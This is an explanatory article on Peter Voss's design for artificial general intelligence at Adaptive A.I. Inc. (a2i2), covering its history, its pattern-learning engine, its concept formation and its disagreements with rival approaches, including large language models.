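# Peter Voss's design for artificial general intelligence at Adaptive A.I. Inc. (a2i2)

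## What Voss set out to build

Peter Voss, an engineer and software entrepreneur, started the Los Angeles company Adaptive A.I. Inc. (a2i2) in December 2001 to build a general-purpose learning engine, a single piece of software that could learn many different tasks without new programming for each. Most AI programs of the time did one job. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) call such work narrow AI in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book in which Voss's design later appeared, and give as examples programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars. Voss wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that can acquire a wide range of knowledge and skills by itself, whatever it knows at the start.

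### The company and the essay

Voss (2001), in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, announced the company under that tentative name on 10 December 2001, in a post to friends, futurists and "thinkers". He aimed to develop and sell an effective general intelligence engine, which he thought would probably be the first. He wanted investors and bright, motivated programmers, who did not need to know any AI because the project covered new territory. Thirteen days later, Voss (2001), in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, had changed the name to Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Inc and was inviting people to one-day sessions in California on the AGI model and the business plan. A year later, Voss (2002), in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, was using the name a2i2 and looking for one or two people to design training and testing tasks, mostly in exchange for equity.

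According to *Job*, a notice for a chief technical officer (Dienes, 2005), the company planned to build commercial products on top of the engine, which would itself serve no particular application. Voss continued the work through three later companies. SmartAction sold call-centre automation based on a2i2's technology from 2008. Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss* dates the second, AGI Innovations, to 2013, while Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* dates it to early 2014. In 2017 Voss founded Aigo, a maker of conversational assistants.

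Voss describes the design in his essay *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), which went online on 22 August 2002 as a chapter of a forthcoming book, then titled *Real AI*. The book (Goertzel and Pennachin) came out in hardcover in November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date and Voss's chapter nearly unchanged. One of the few changes is to the size of the prototype's database. In 2002 Voss wrote that a prototype on an ordinary PC could handle several complex patterns a second with well over a million features in its database. In the printed chapter, the figure is hundreds of thousands of features.

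Shane Legg, then at a2i2 and later a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the essay's section on other research and gave the book its final title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends around 2002 for a less provocative title than "Real AI", and Legg suggesting "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned only later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Voss's workshop invitation from December 2001 already contains both the phrase and the abbreviation, so either Goertzel's date is slightly late or people were already using the term.

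Voss proposed a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind that specifies how memory, perception, learning, reasoning and action work together. Two well-known earlier architectures are SOAR, which grew out of Allen Newell's attempt at a unified theory of cognition, and ACT-R, a framework for modelling human psychology. Goertzel and Pennachin thought that SOAR research had moved away from human-level ambitions to experiments in limited domains, and that ACT-R worked best as a model of people doing fairly simple tasks. They loosely grouped a2i2 with attempts to reach AGI using neural networks.

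A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, hold what it has learned. The standard way to train one is backpropagation, which measures the error in the network's output, then works backwards through the network, changing each weight a little to reduce the error. Voss wanted a2i2's engine to learn incrementally, which means learning from each new experience as it arrives, without retraining on the whole body of data. He grants that backpropagation is one of the most powerful ways to learn from examples with known answers, but objects in a footnote that it does not lend itself to incremental learning.

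### What counts as general intelligence

Voss first defines intelligence in general as an entity's ability to achieve goals, with greater intelligence meaning that it can cope with more complex and novel situations. By this definition, a thermostat has very little intelligence and an autonomous flight control system has a fair amount, so the definition does not separate specialised machines from general ones. Voss therefore adds adaptivity, the ability to deal with changing and new requirements, and grades it by how much can change and how permanent the change is. Imprinting, such as a gosling's attachment to the first moving thing it sees, is narrow in scope but very lasting, while inventive, abstract problem solving is at the far end of the scale.

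Voss defines general intelligence as the domain-independent skills an entity needs to acquire knowledge in many domains. He also describes it as the ability, in principle, to learn anything. He requires this learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive.

Autonomous learning happens partly through mere exposure to sense data and partly through exploration and experiment. Voss calls the exploratory kind "self-supervised", though most researchers now use that term for training a model to predict hidden parts of its data. Goal-directed learning serves varying goals, which may come from the designers, a user or the system itself. This makes it selective, because most sense data is irrelevant to any current goal. Adaptive learning is cumulative, fits new knowledge into old, takes account of context and adjusts when goals or surroundings change. Voss also expects it to make entirely new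 abilities possible.

Voss applies these ideas to animals too. He sees generality as a continuum from hard-coded responses, through the considerable learning ability of a dog, to self-aware human learning. He can therefore count work on a dog-like system as work on general intelligence, and his development plan depends on this.

The definition does not depend on how much a system knows. In a December 2005 lecture, Voss (2006) pointed out that dictionaries contain a great deal of knowledge but have no intelligence. In the essay, he argues more practically that a system able to acquire knowledge can build up and update its own store, so if AGI is possible, much of the work of entering facts and coding skills by hand is wasted. A general learner can also pick up a speciality, whereas a specialised program cannot turn itself into a general learner. Voss adds that the system must be able to apply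 what it acquires, so merely collecting facts would not be enough.

Voss's definition of AGI is one of many. In September 2026 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that in his personal view AGI was here, and NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted, but ARC-AGI-3 may be the closest in spirit to Voss's definition. It puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, where the system has to work out the goals itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The test's makers want to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and they caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

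Voss uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to illustrate how generality reduces performance at a particular task. He writes that, all other things being equal, it would not have won at chess if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness. This is hard to dispute if computing power and engineering time are fixed. Voss accepts that an early general system will therefore probably perform worse than specialised programs at the tasks they were built for.

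Voss expects his system to grow as a seed AI, which starts with a small set of abilities, uses them to learn more, and eventually improves its own design. He divides this process into two phases. In the first, programmers code the basic skills that let the system acquire a large amount of specific knowledge. In the second, the system understands its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. Voss describes both phases as self-improvement, but in the first the system only adds to its knowledge, and people still write the mechanisms by which it learns. The second phase requires the kind of conceptual understanding that the early prototypes leave out.

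### What such a system needs

Voss derives from the definition features he considers irreducible. The system must have senses, because a learner that does not depend on programmers has to get its information from a real or virtual world. Senses also ground concepts, giving them meaning by tying them to features the system itself has detected.

The system must have a coherent store because cumulative learning has to keep earlier knowledge, relate each new item to it and continually revise the whole. The store must also support concept formation, which means grouping experiences by shared features into categories that can apply to new cases. A system that kept every experience separate would have nothing to generalise from. Voss favours vectors for this, which are lists of numbers that each describe a thing by its features. He presents them as an effective format, but the definition does not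 rule out others.

The outputs have to be adaptive because autonomous learning includes experimenting, which requires the system to act. Some of the actions Voss has in mind are external, such as moving, communicating or handling a device. Others adjust the system's own learning rate, its tolerance for noise, and where it directs its senses and at what resolution.

Because the system has to interact, it must handle patterns in time. Perception has to recognise sequences, behaviour consists of sequences, and thinking itself takes time. Voss complains that many AI systems handle only static data, or rely on someone to convert sequences into a static form beforehand. A system that must respond while events are still unfolding cannot wait for that conversion.

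The system has to be selective about data, both because it pursues goals and because the world offers far more detail than any task requires or any machine can process. AI developers usually chose and formatted the data themselves, and Voss remarks that the intelligence in that step is theirs, not the software's. An autonomous learner has to decide for itself which data to take in, and in how much detail. It should still use several senses, because senses directed at the same object give context to one another. Since sense data are noisy and incomplete, it also has to match patterns approximately.

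Twenty years later, Voss was still working this way. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) starts from the core requirements of human-like intelligence and derives the steps of development from them.

### The order of work

In the essay, Voss planned to build a series of working prototypes with low resolution and small capacity. He would deal with scaling mainly in theory and leave commercial performance to separate development tracks. He cared more about how a system acquired an ability, and above all whether it had learned its concepts or a programmer had supplied them, so he did not aim to match the scores of specialised programs. The team would first build a development framework, then the memory core and its interfaces, and then the separate cognitive abilities. After that, it would combine those abilities into an integrated low-level cognition whose functions it could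 extend.

Voss thought the computers of 2002 were good enough for practical AGI, given the right design, though he expected scaling up to human-level storage and processing to take very large resources.

a2i2 used a configurable two-dimensional virtual world instead of robots, because Voss held that developers could test most aspects of AGI in simulation without the time, money and complexity that robotics demands. He also proposed to give the system very limited senses and movement. He argued that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, show that high intelligence does not need more. But Keller could see and hear until she was about nineteen months old and had a keen sense of touch all her life, and Hawking grew up able-bodied. Both also had human brains, which evolution had shaped for a full set of senses. Their lives show that an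 intelligent person can do without some senses or movement, but not that a machine can become intelligent when it starts with very little of either.

Voss planned to build animal-level cognition before language and logic. He describes the core challenge as the conceptual learning ability of higher primates or young children, and he calls robotics, language and formal logic a "costly sideshow" at this stage because the step from animal to human seems small. In support he cites genetics, the evolutionary timetable, developmental psychology, and findings in cognitive psychology which suggest that general pattern processing underlies all higher thought. In a2i2's engine a pattern is a stored set of feature values, either static or unfolding in time. Voss expected abstract thought, language and logic to grow out of operations on such patterns, with no new foundations. If he was right, starting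 with language would mean working on it before the abilities it depends on. But a small genetic difference could still be hard to engineer, and the evidence he cites does not show which modest changes turn an ape's mind into a human one.

### The limits of the essay

Voss takes the existence of general intelligence as given. He calls the idea controversial and cites an article by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson on the general intelligence factor. That factor describes a statistical pattern in which people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern does not show that a compact set of mechanisms can learn anything.

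Goertzel and Pennachin, the book's editors, were more doubtful about human generality. They write that much of human intelligence is specialised for situations from our evolutionary past, such as social life, vision and the control of movement. Most people, for instance, estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting. Outside these specialised areas, people are general only "in principle", through slow and cumbersome means like mathematics and computer programming. This is compatible with Voss's definition, which also concerns what an entity can learn in principle. It is a bigger problem for his engineering plan, because if human competence owes much to specialised circuitry, a small general core may learn far more slowly than a person does.

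Voss's essay is mainly about roughly animal-level ability. It covers higher cognition only briefly, listing language, logic and abstract concepts towards the end as future work. Voss claims that these need no further foundations, which he calls a controversial view, and he supports this claim less than almost anything else in the design.

Voss also leaves out some details of the algorithms because they were proprietary. He names the established techniques he drew on and explains what each part of the engine is for, but an outside researcher could not have rebuilt the engine from the essay.

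## How the a2i2 engine was designed to learn

The a2i2 engine perceives, learns and acts by working on patterns, which it encodes as vectors of feature values. Voss divides the software into a cognitive core, control and interface logic, and probes.

### The three parts

The cognitive core holds everything the system has learned in a single network of nodes and links, including the things it has perceived, the associations between them and the actions it can perform. A learned movement is the same kind of data as a learned shape, and there is no separate database of facts or program for each learned skill. The nodes and links come in several types that behave differently.

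The control and interface logic runs the engine's cycle. It calls the learning and housekeeping routines, adjusts settings such as the learning rate, and exchanges data with the outside through a component Voss calls the Interface Manager.

Probes are pluggable sensors and actuators. A sensor probe has a programmable feature extractor, which turns raw data into feature values, and has controls that set where it looks and in how much detail. Voss lists probes for images, sound, keyboard input, databases and the internet, and a "system probe" that monitors and controls the engine itself. Goertzel and Pennachin write that a2i2 wanted to build ever more complex "virtual primates", but warn against taking the phrase too literally. The first one perceived images and sounds of the Windows environment and could perform simple actions there.

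### From the senses to a stored pattern

Suppose a visual probe senses a ball in a2i2's two-dimensional virtual world. The feature extractor reduces the ball to numbers, say a size of 0.40 and a brightness of 0.60 on scales from 0 to 1. The pair (0.40, 0.60) is a point on a plane. A real pattern would have many more features, and a pattern with a hundred features is a point in a space of a hundred dimensions. Similar things are close together in this space, so they form clusters without anyone labeling them.

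The core compares the new pattern with those it already holds. Matching is usually winner-take-all, which means the engine uses only the best match. It can also return a group of similar patterns, or make a forced choice, which presumably means picking the best match even when none is good. Matching also works on incomplete data, so if the engine is given the ball's size but not its brightness, it can find the stored ball and fill in the missing value.

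The engine acquires patterns through what Voss calls a proprietary adaptation of lazy learning. As Mitchell explains in a machine learning textbook, a lazy learner stores its training examples and does not generalise until it has to classify a new case. It then works out an answer from how the new case relates to the stored ones. Such systems typically discard the answer afterwards, according to Aha (1997) in *Lazy Learning*, the collection Voss cites. Lazy learning suits incremental learning because the system can use an example as soon as it has stored it. However, the memory keeps growing, so the system has more to search at every lookup.

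a2i2 limited this growth by merging and deleting patterns. When a new pattern is close enough to a stored one, the engine consolidates the two, a process that Voss calls "nudging". He describes it as similar to Hebbian learning, in which connections grow stronger between units that are active together. How close is close enough depends on a tolerance for noise and error, which the engine adjusts as it runs. Stored patterns also have fuzzy tolerances of their own, so that a match is a matter of degree.

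The real rules are proprietary, but an illustration with invented numbers shows how nudging could work. Suppose the stored ball (0.40, 0.60) has a tolerance of 0.10, and that the engine moves a stored pattern a tenth of the way towards each input it absorbs. An input arrives at (0.44, 0.58). Its distance from the stored pattern is

$$\sqrt{(0.44-0.40)^2+(0.58-0.60)^2}=\sqrt{0.002}\approx 0.045$$

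This is within the tolerance, so the stored pattern moves to (0.404, 0.598) and the engine does not store the input separately. The next input, (0.80, 0.20), is about 0.56 away and becomes a new node. With a tolerance of 0.60, the engine would have merged the two objects, so the tolerance largely determines what the system can tell apart.

Merging makes the engine less lazy than Mitchell's kind of learner, since it generalises a little with each input and cannot recover the originals. It also lets patterns drift. Forty inputs in a row, each 0.10 ahead of the stored ball in the same direction, would move it 0.40 across the space, and none would count as new. This is useful if the light in a room is slowly fading, but harmful if the system needs to remember what the ball first looked like. Moving the pattern 1/*n* of the way to the *n*th example, instead of always a tenth, would keep it at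 the exact average and make it steadily harder to shift. Nudging does collect some statistics, but Voss does not say which ones or how the engine uses them. He mentions the ability to freeze important knowledge as an advantage an engineered mind could have over a brain, but does not describe how to do it.

The engine deletes patterns that are unimportant "as judged by various criteria". Voss does not name the criteria. How often a pattern occurs would be a poor guide by itself, because a system may encounter a fire only once and still need to remember it.

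Irrelevant features also cause problems for any method that compares whole patterns by distance. If the ball had twenty additional irrelevant features, each differing by 0.10 between the stored pattern and the first input, the distance would rise from 0.045 to about 0.45, and the engine would treat a nearly identical ball as something new. Voss's engine can recall patterns by any dimension, so it could compare the balls on size and brightness alone, but something has to choose those two dimensions. In his design, this is done through focus and selection, which the system is supposed to learn. For instance, it might scan a scene coarsely and look closely only where something seems out of place.

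### Growing Neural Gas

The network also has to grow, with more nodes where the data or the system's goals call for finer distinctions. Voss took this idea from Growing Neural Gas, an algorithm from 1995. Fritzke, in *A Growing Neural Gas Network Learns Topologies*, describes a network of units, each with a position $w$ in the space of inputs. Edges join some of the units and record only which ones are neighbours. The network starts with two units at random positions and repeats these steps for each input $\xi$:

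1. Find the nearest unit $s_1$ and the second-nearest $s_2$. Add one to the age of every edge that leaves $s_1$.
2. Add the squared distance $\|w_{s_1}-\xi\|^2$ to an error counter for $s_1$.
3. Move $s_1$ towards the input by $\Delta w_{s_1}=\varepsilon_b(\xi-w_{s_1})$, and each of its direct neighbours $n$ by the smaller amount $\Delta w_n=\varepsilon_n(\xi-w_n)$.
4. Connect $s_1$ and $s_2$ with an edge. If they already have one, reset its age to zero.
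5. Remove edges older than a set maximum, and any units that this leaves without edges.
6. After every $\lambda$ inputs, find the unit $q$ with the largest error and its neighbour $f$ with the largest error. Insert a new unit $r$ halfway between them, at $w_r=0.5(w_q+w_f)$, and replace the edge between $q$ and $f$ with edges from $r$ to both. Multiply the errors of $q$ and $f$ by a constant $\alpha$, and give $r$ the reduced error of $q$.
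7. Multiply all errors by a constant slightly below one, so that old errors fade.

The error counters show where the network represents its inputs badly, and the network adds new units there. Edge ageing removes connections between units that have moved apart. In one simulation, Fritzke used $\varepsilon_b=0.2$, $\varepsilon_n=0.006$, $\lambda=100$ and $\alpha=0.5$, with a maximum edge age of 50. After 20,000 inputs, the network had adapted to data whose number of dimensions varied from region to region.

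The earlier "neural gas" method of Martinetz and Schulten requires choosing the number of units in advance, and its settings must decay over a fixed number of steps. Fritzke's network can keep growing with constant settings, so it is a much better model for a system that never stops learning.

Voss says he took the network's self-organising topology from Fritzke's growing neural gas. It lets the density of nodes adjust to the data, the goals or both. The goals are a2i2's addition, since in Fritzke's basic algorithm only error determines where nodes go. Fritzke does point out that a version combined with supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) could use any criterion for inserting nodes. A designer could therefore add nodes where mistakes do most harm to a goal. Voss gives no insertion rule for a2i2, and does not mention Fritzke's error counters or ageing edges.

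Voss wanted a machine that could learn instantly, on demand, and he cites research on learning from a single example, so he may well have needed a different rule from the one in Fritzke's network. If the ball at (0.404, 0.598) were the nearest unit in that network, the unfamiliar input (0.80, 0.20) would pull the ball to about (0.483, 0.518) and add 0.315 to the ball's error, rather than become a node. The network would add a new unit nearby only if the ball had the largest error at the next insertion. A tolerance rule like the one in the illustration does learn instantly, but it risks storing every odd input, whether or not it matters.

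### Association and context

Links in a2i2's core mark neighbours and also connect patterns that occur together or in sequence, that are close in space, or that come from the same sense or the same group of features. Voss compares the overall structure to Goertzel's "dual network", which combines a hierarchy with a web of associations.

The main function of these links is priming. When the engine recognises one pattern, activation spreads along the links and makes related patterns easier to recognise. Suppose an input matches a coin with a score of 0.5 and a button with a score of 0.4. Without context, the engine picks the coin. If it has just recognised a shirt, and this adds 0.2 to the button's score, it picks the button, which now scores 0.6. The numbers are again invented, but Voss says that priming helps settle ambiguous matches and choose between alternatives according to context.

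The engine adapts how far activation spreads and how quickly it fades, among other settings. The patterns active at any moment, through perception or priming, make up its short-term memory, so it does not need a separate store. When activation is very strong and there is little sensory input, the engine may "recognise" a stored pattern that is not in its input, which is perhaps the nearest the design comes to imagination. Voss left two extensions for later, keeping context active for longer and feeding activation back so that the system could continue processing without input. The early prototypes therefore had little of what people would call a train of thought.

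### Action and self-adjustment

The engine learns actions as well as perceptions. Programmers can supply some actions with a configuration script, a trainer can teach others, and the system can discover more by trying things at random. Stimulus-response links tie an action to a particular pattern or to a whole context, and can trigger the action or inhibit it. Reinforcement learning adjusts these links as the system experiences reward and punishment. For example, if touching spiky objects keeps setting back a goal, the sight of one should come to inhibit movement towards it.

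This leaves the problem of delayed rewards. A creature that finds food at the end of a maze has made many turns and has to work out which helped. Goertzel and Pennachin describe one solution, used in John Holland's classifier systems, where all the rules active since the stimulus share the reward. Voss says that the engine evaluates feedback from a goal system, but doesn't say how it divides the credit.

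The engine can also act on itself through the system probe, which gives it readings of its internal state and lets it change its settings, including its exploration rate and the priority of its goals. Because this works through a probe, the engine could in principle learn to manage itself in the same way as it learns to move. For instance, it might learn to look at things in more detail after a series of poor matches.

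In the version of the essay printed in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, Voss describes this self-monitoring as the cognitive aspect of emotion and mentions curiosity, boredom, pleasure and disappointment. He also has the engine switch between modes such as exploration and caution and evaluate how well each is working. These are control signals, and his argument does not require the machine to feel anything. He gives no rule for when boredom should start or what it should change. A badly tuned rule could stop the engine from learning, because an engine that loosened its tolerance whenever it matched poorly would soon match everything.

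### How concepts are meant to arise

Voss thinks concepts are probably the most important aspect of AGI design. He treats a concept as a fuzzy region in the space of features, with a range of acceptable values for each feature. A system that had seen many balls would have a concept of a ball with a narrow range for roundness, a wide one for size and almost no restriction on colour, reflecting how much each feature varied among the patterns it held.

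Goertzel and Pennachin name objectivist epistemology, Ayn Rand's theory of knowledge, as one of Voss's inspirations, and Voss cites her book on it. Rand held that people form a concept by grouping things that share a characteristic and leaving out its exact measurement in each case. Replacing single values with ranges is a fairly direct way to program this.

Separate ranges are sometimes too crude to define a concept. Dogs vary greatly in height and weight, but a concept defined by separate ranges for each would include an animal as short as a terrier and as heavy as a mastiff. Voss allows for this when he writes that the ranges can have complex relationships. A cluster of stored patterns might exclude such an animal without an explicit rule, since it would have nodes for terriers and mastiffs but none near that combination of height and weight.

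These concepts are grounded because their ranges refer to values that the probes have measured. But the feature extractors limit what the system can ground. If none of them measures anything related to shape, clustering can't produce the concept of a ball. Voss wanted extractors that the system could adjust, but he also lists self-adapting extractors among the crucial areas that AI research had neglected. Programmers therefore probably supplied many of the early engine's basic features, even if the system formed its own concepts from them. Voss and Jovanović later accepted a similar arrangement, arguing that an effective AGI can use separate pre-processing for vision, touch and sound.

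Context is supposed to change what a concept covers. Someone looking for a place to sit may treat a low wall as a seat, though it would not normally count as one. Priming could produce this effect by activating the concept of a seat strongly enough for a weak match to be selected. The engine would also have to keep such exceptions from permanently shifting the concept, or it would eventually classify every wall as a seat.

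The essay explains how similar patterns come to lie close together, but leaves out most of the steps from there to an abstract concept. The engine has to determine where one cluster ends and another begins, and which features define each cluster. It may also need to give each cluster its own node, so that other concepts can refer to it. Voss mentions other mechanisms that group patterns by association or function, which might bring together a chair and a beanbag, but does not explain how they work.

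Higher categories are even harder. Voss and Jovanović show a hierarchy that runs from the individual Rover to the concept of a dog to the abstract category of animals. Dogs, herrings and wasps differ so much in size, shape and movement that ranges wide enough for all three would also let in many things that are not animals. Ideas such as debt or permission have no typical appearance. Voss's list of future work includes "abstract and merged concept formation", categorisation by arbitrary dimensions, and deduction through the selective activation of concepts, but he gives no algorithm for any of them.

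Much of this was not yet in place in 2023. The company's system no longer had the low-level vector support that this account of concepts depends on. Voss and Jovanović planned to restore vector pattern learning to the knowledge graph, the network of nodes and links that stores the system's knowledge, and to add abstraction and concept formation, in real time and in the background.

### Old parts in a new combination

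Most of the engine's components already existed. Goertzel and Pennachin describe a2i2 as integrating several neural-network-type learning algorithms on one flexible, network-like data structure. They write that many of these algorithms had "been used before, but only in an isolated way", rather than as parts of a whole mind. Voss claims several novel algorithms, in particular a new way of encoding fuzziness, but says the key innovation was selecting and integrating established technologies and earlier insights.

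Integration can be an advance if the parts make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, priming can decide between possible matches when distance alone does not, and feedback from actions can show which distinctions are worth keeping. But integration also makes the engine hard to tune. A higher noise tolerance merges more patterns, which leaves fewer nodes to link and prime, and may attach one learned response to objects that need different responses. Voss chose to experiment, to accept algorithms that people did not yet understand well, and to let feedback loops set as many of the parameters as possible.

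Voss has kept to the same basic mechanisms in his current system. His post about it, *The Secret is Out*, lists pattern learning, matching, prediction, completion, association and generalisation, along with memory, imitation and some reinforcement learning. The system still does not use backpropagation.

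## Where Voss disagreed with other approaches to AI

Voss rejected other mainstream methods besides backpropagation. In the 2002 essay, he lists twelve choices that set his project apart from most AI research, and explains why so few people shared them with what he admits is a caricature. In it, 80% of people working in AI do not believe in general intelligence. Of those who do, 80% think human-level AI is impossible or very distant. Of the remainder, 80% work on specialised projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of those left have a poor conceptual framework. That leaves one researcher in 625. But some of the people who disagreed with him were also trying to build general intelligence, and had better reasons for their methods than he gave them in the caricature.

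### Learned or hand-entered knowledge

Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, is the best-known attempt to give a computer common sense by entering it by hand. Trained staff write facts about the world in a formal logical language, and an inference engine draws conclusions from them. According to Goertzel and Pennachin, Cyc's developers believe that the largest part of building AGI is creating a knowledge base of all human common sense in explicit form. One good argument for this is that people rarely state what everyone knows, such as that nobody can be in two places at once, so a machine has few chances to learn it. Another is that a system that starts with such facts can reason from them immediately, in steps a person can inspect.

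Voss and Legg doubt that even a very large store of facts would produce much general intelligence, because Cyc lacks the mechanisms to acquire knowledge by itself. They also raise the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols in a program get their meaning. A program may contain many facts about cats and dogs, but if it has never seen or dealt with an animal, its symbol for a cat connects only to other symbols. They add that such systems are brittle and break when requirements change or data fall outside the range their designers foresaw.

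Goertzel and Pennachin largely agree with Voss about Cyc. They think its knowledge could be useful to a mature AGI but covers only a small part of what a mind needs. They also point out that classical logic handles uncertainty badly and offers no way to choose among countless valid inferences.

However, Voss and Legg make a similar objection to Goertzel's own project, Novamente, which they consider probably the closest to a2i2 in its aims. Novamente combines spreading activation with built-in structures for logical, causal, spatial and temporal relations. Voss and Legg grant that this makes its internal state easier to understand than that of a purely neural design. But they worry that programmers who write the rules for handling these relations build in assumptions about the world that the system never got from experience. If an assumption is wrong somewhere, the system may be unable to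 revise it.

Goertzel and Pennachin think that whether a system learns from experience or receives its knowledge from experts matters more than whether it uses logic. A rule of uncertain logic can be arithmetic on numbers attached to nodes and links, much like the rule that passes activation through a neural network. Only about a quarter of Novamente's roughly two dozen cognitive processes are logical, and its design lets it form its own logical statements from experience. They also had a practical reason for building more structure into the later designs. Antimagicians, an experimental program from 1994, had very few built-in structures. Its developers expected the structures of a mind to emerge as it ran, but this did not happen.

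Their case for a hybrid also rests on their view that much of human intelligence is specialised. They call a system fully general at complexity $N$ if it can achieve any goal of complexity $N$ in any environment of complexity $N$. They believe people are fully general only for small $N$. If so, a design with only general mechanisms would do well at simple problems but get stuck on complex ones.

Voss could answer that the failure of one sparse program does not show that a better-chosen minimum would fail too. He could also object that Novamente's designers planned to feed it existing databases, which brings back the grounding problem. But his own engine also had built-in assumptions, since programmers wrote its rules for matching and merging patterns. The disagreement is about how much to build in, and Voss's company later built in more. The Aigo system that Voss and Jovanović tested in 2023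 started with a basic ontology of a few thousand general concepts, such as person, animal and red. It also still contained rule systems that they wanted to eliminate.

A fair test would give the same experience to two versions of one learner, one with built-in relations such as cause and containment and one without, and then move both to a world where some of these relations work differently. Voss is right if the version without built-in relations learns them anyway and copes better with the move, while Goertzel and Pennachin are right if it never learns them.

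### Designing, evolving or copying a mind

Evolutionary programming creates many variants of a program, keeps those that score best, and varies them again. Voss considers it a powerful way to optimise large sets of variables but a poor way to build a mind. It takes very many trials, and its results are hard to understand or maintain. It also needs a score to select by, and no known function measures general intelligence on a single scale.

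Evolution can work without such a score. Natural evolution had no measure of intelligence, and it produced people. Goertzel and Pennachin describe Tierra, a simulation by Thomas Ray in which the organisms were programs written in a machine language of 32 instructions. Ray set no external measure of fitness, so a program succeeded if it copied itself among the others. But Tierra settled into a stable state once its programs had optimised their copying. A later version on a network produced multicellular organisms with slightly different kinds of cells before it too stopped becoming more complex. Hugo de Garis tried a compromise, evolving small neural circuits for particular functions and assembling them into a whole. This requires a score only for each circuit, although someone still has to decide which circuits a mind needs.

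Voss also opposed copying the brain, which he compared to building a bird. Engineers found it much easier to build aeroplanes that fly by thrust than to reverse-engineer birds and fly by flapping wings. A brain carries machinery for growth, reproduction and self-repair that a computer does not need. A designed mind could also do things that brains cannot, such as recall information exactly, unlearn it deliberately and retrace its own reasoning. Voss still valued the brain as a source of ideas, since it was the only working example of high-level general intelligence.

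Copying a human brain is attractive because it requires no theory of intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin call an exact digital copy an "almost sure way" to create AGI, because the human brain is already known to produce intelligence. They found Ray Kurzweil's argument that this might be feasible around 2030 to 2050 reasonably convincing, but noted that no brain scanner of the time had both the spatial and the temporal resolution needed to follow a thought. Their own experience supports Voss, though. As they developed Novamente and its predecessor, they increasingly departed from the brain because other methods ran more efficiently on the available computers.

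The aeroplane analogy has a weakness. Aircraft builders could measure lift and drag and see whether a machine left the ground, but Voss admits that no agreed tests exist for low-level general intelligence. His objection to evolution therefore partly applies to his own approach, because an engineer can't easily tell whether a change has made the system more general. Engineers can still reason about a design they understand, but Voss was willing to use algorithms that nobody understood well.

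Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, has since succeeded by combining design and search. People design the network and choose what to train it for, and an automatic process finds the weights. The resulting network is about as opaque as the evolved programs Voss disliked. Marcus (2026) complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders know little about how OpenAI's model works. Opacity makes such a model harder to trust, but it has not prevented the model from becoming very capable.

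The strongest evidence against Voss's view on copying the brain would be a simulated animal brain that learned new tasks as the living animal does, built by people who could not explain why it worked. The aeroplane analogy holds if designers working from a specification they understand achieve the same range of learning before anyone builds such a simulation.

### Learning continuously or training in advance

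In 2002 Voss complained that many AI systems did all their learning in one batch, and that some could not adapt beyond their training data without retraining or reprogramming. Backpropagation encourages this because the same weights contribute to many different answers. Take a tiny network that computes

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

and has weights of 0.5 and 0.5. For the input (1, 1) it gives 1, which is correct. Now it has to learn that the input (1, 0) should give 0. Training on this example alone changes only $w_1$, because $x_2$ is zero, and brings $w_1$ down to 0. The network then gets the new example right, but gives 0.5 for the old one. Weights of 0 and 1 would get both right, and training on the two examples together would find them.

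Researchers call this loss of old skills during new training "catastrophic forgetting". *CLaaS* (2026) cites work on it from as early as 1989 and lists remedies such as mixing stored or synthetic examples of earlier tasks into the new training. a2i2's engine avoided much of the problem by storing unfamiliar patterns as separate nodes.

By 2023 the main rival to Voss's approach was the large language model, a neural network that learns from a vast body of text by predicting what comes next. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) thought it extremely unlikely that fairly minor improvements would turn such models into AGI. They objected that the models made things up, suffered from catastrophic forgetting, did not acquire most of their knowledge interactively or in real time, and relied on correlations, which could not support robust reasoning. In *Concepts is All You Need*,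 Voss and Jovanović added three objections to the models' vectors. The vectors reflect which words occur together or help with prediction, whereas Voss wanted them to reflect features of real things. They also have the same number of dimensions for every concept and do not change while people use the model.

Voss and Jovanović also blamed researchers' incentives. In what they call the "Narrow AI trap", developers under pressure for quick results use their own intelligence to beat a benchmark instead of building a system that could work out the solution itself. They expected early general systems to do badly on existing benchmarks, so judging progress by those benchmarks would make the approach they favored look worse than narrow AI.

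Of these arguments, the one about reasoning has held up worst. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in graph theory.

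The objection about unchanging vectors was only partly right even in 2023. Training fixes a model's weights and each word's initial vector, but the model then recomputes the vectors based on the surrounding text. The word "bank" therefore has different vectors in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. This lets a model pick up new information from its context, the text and other input it is currently processing, without changing its weights.

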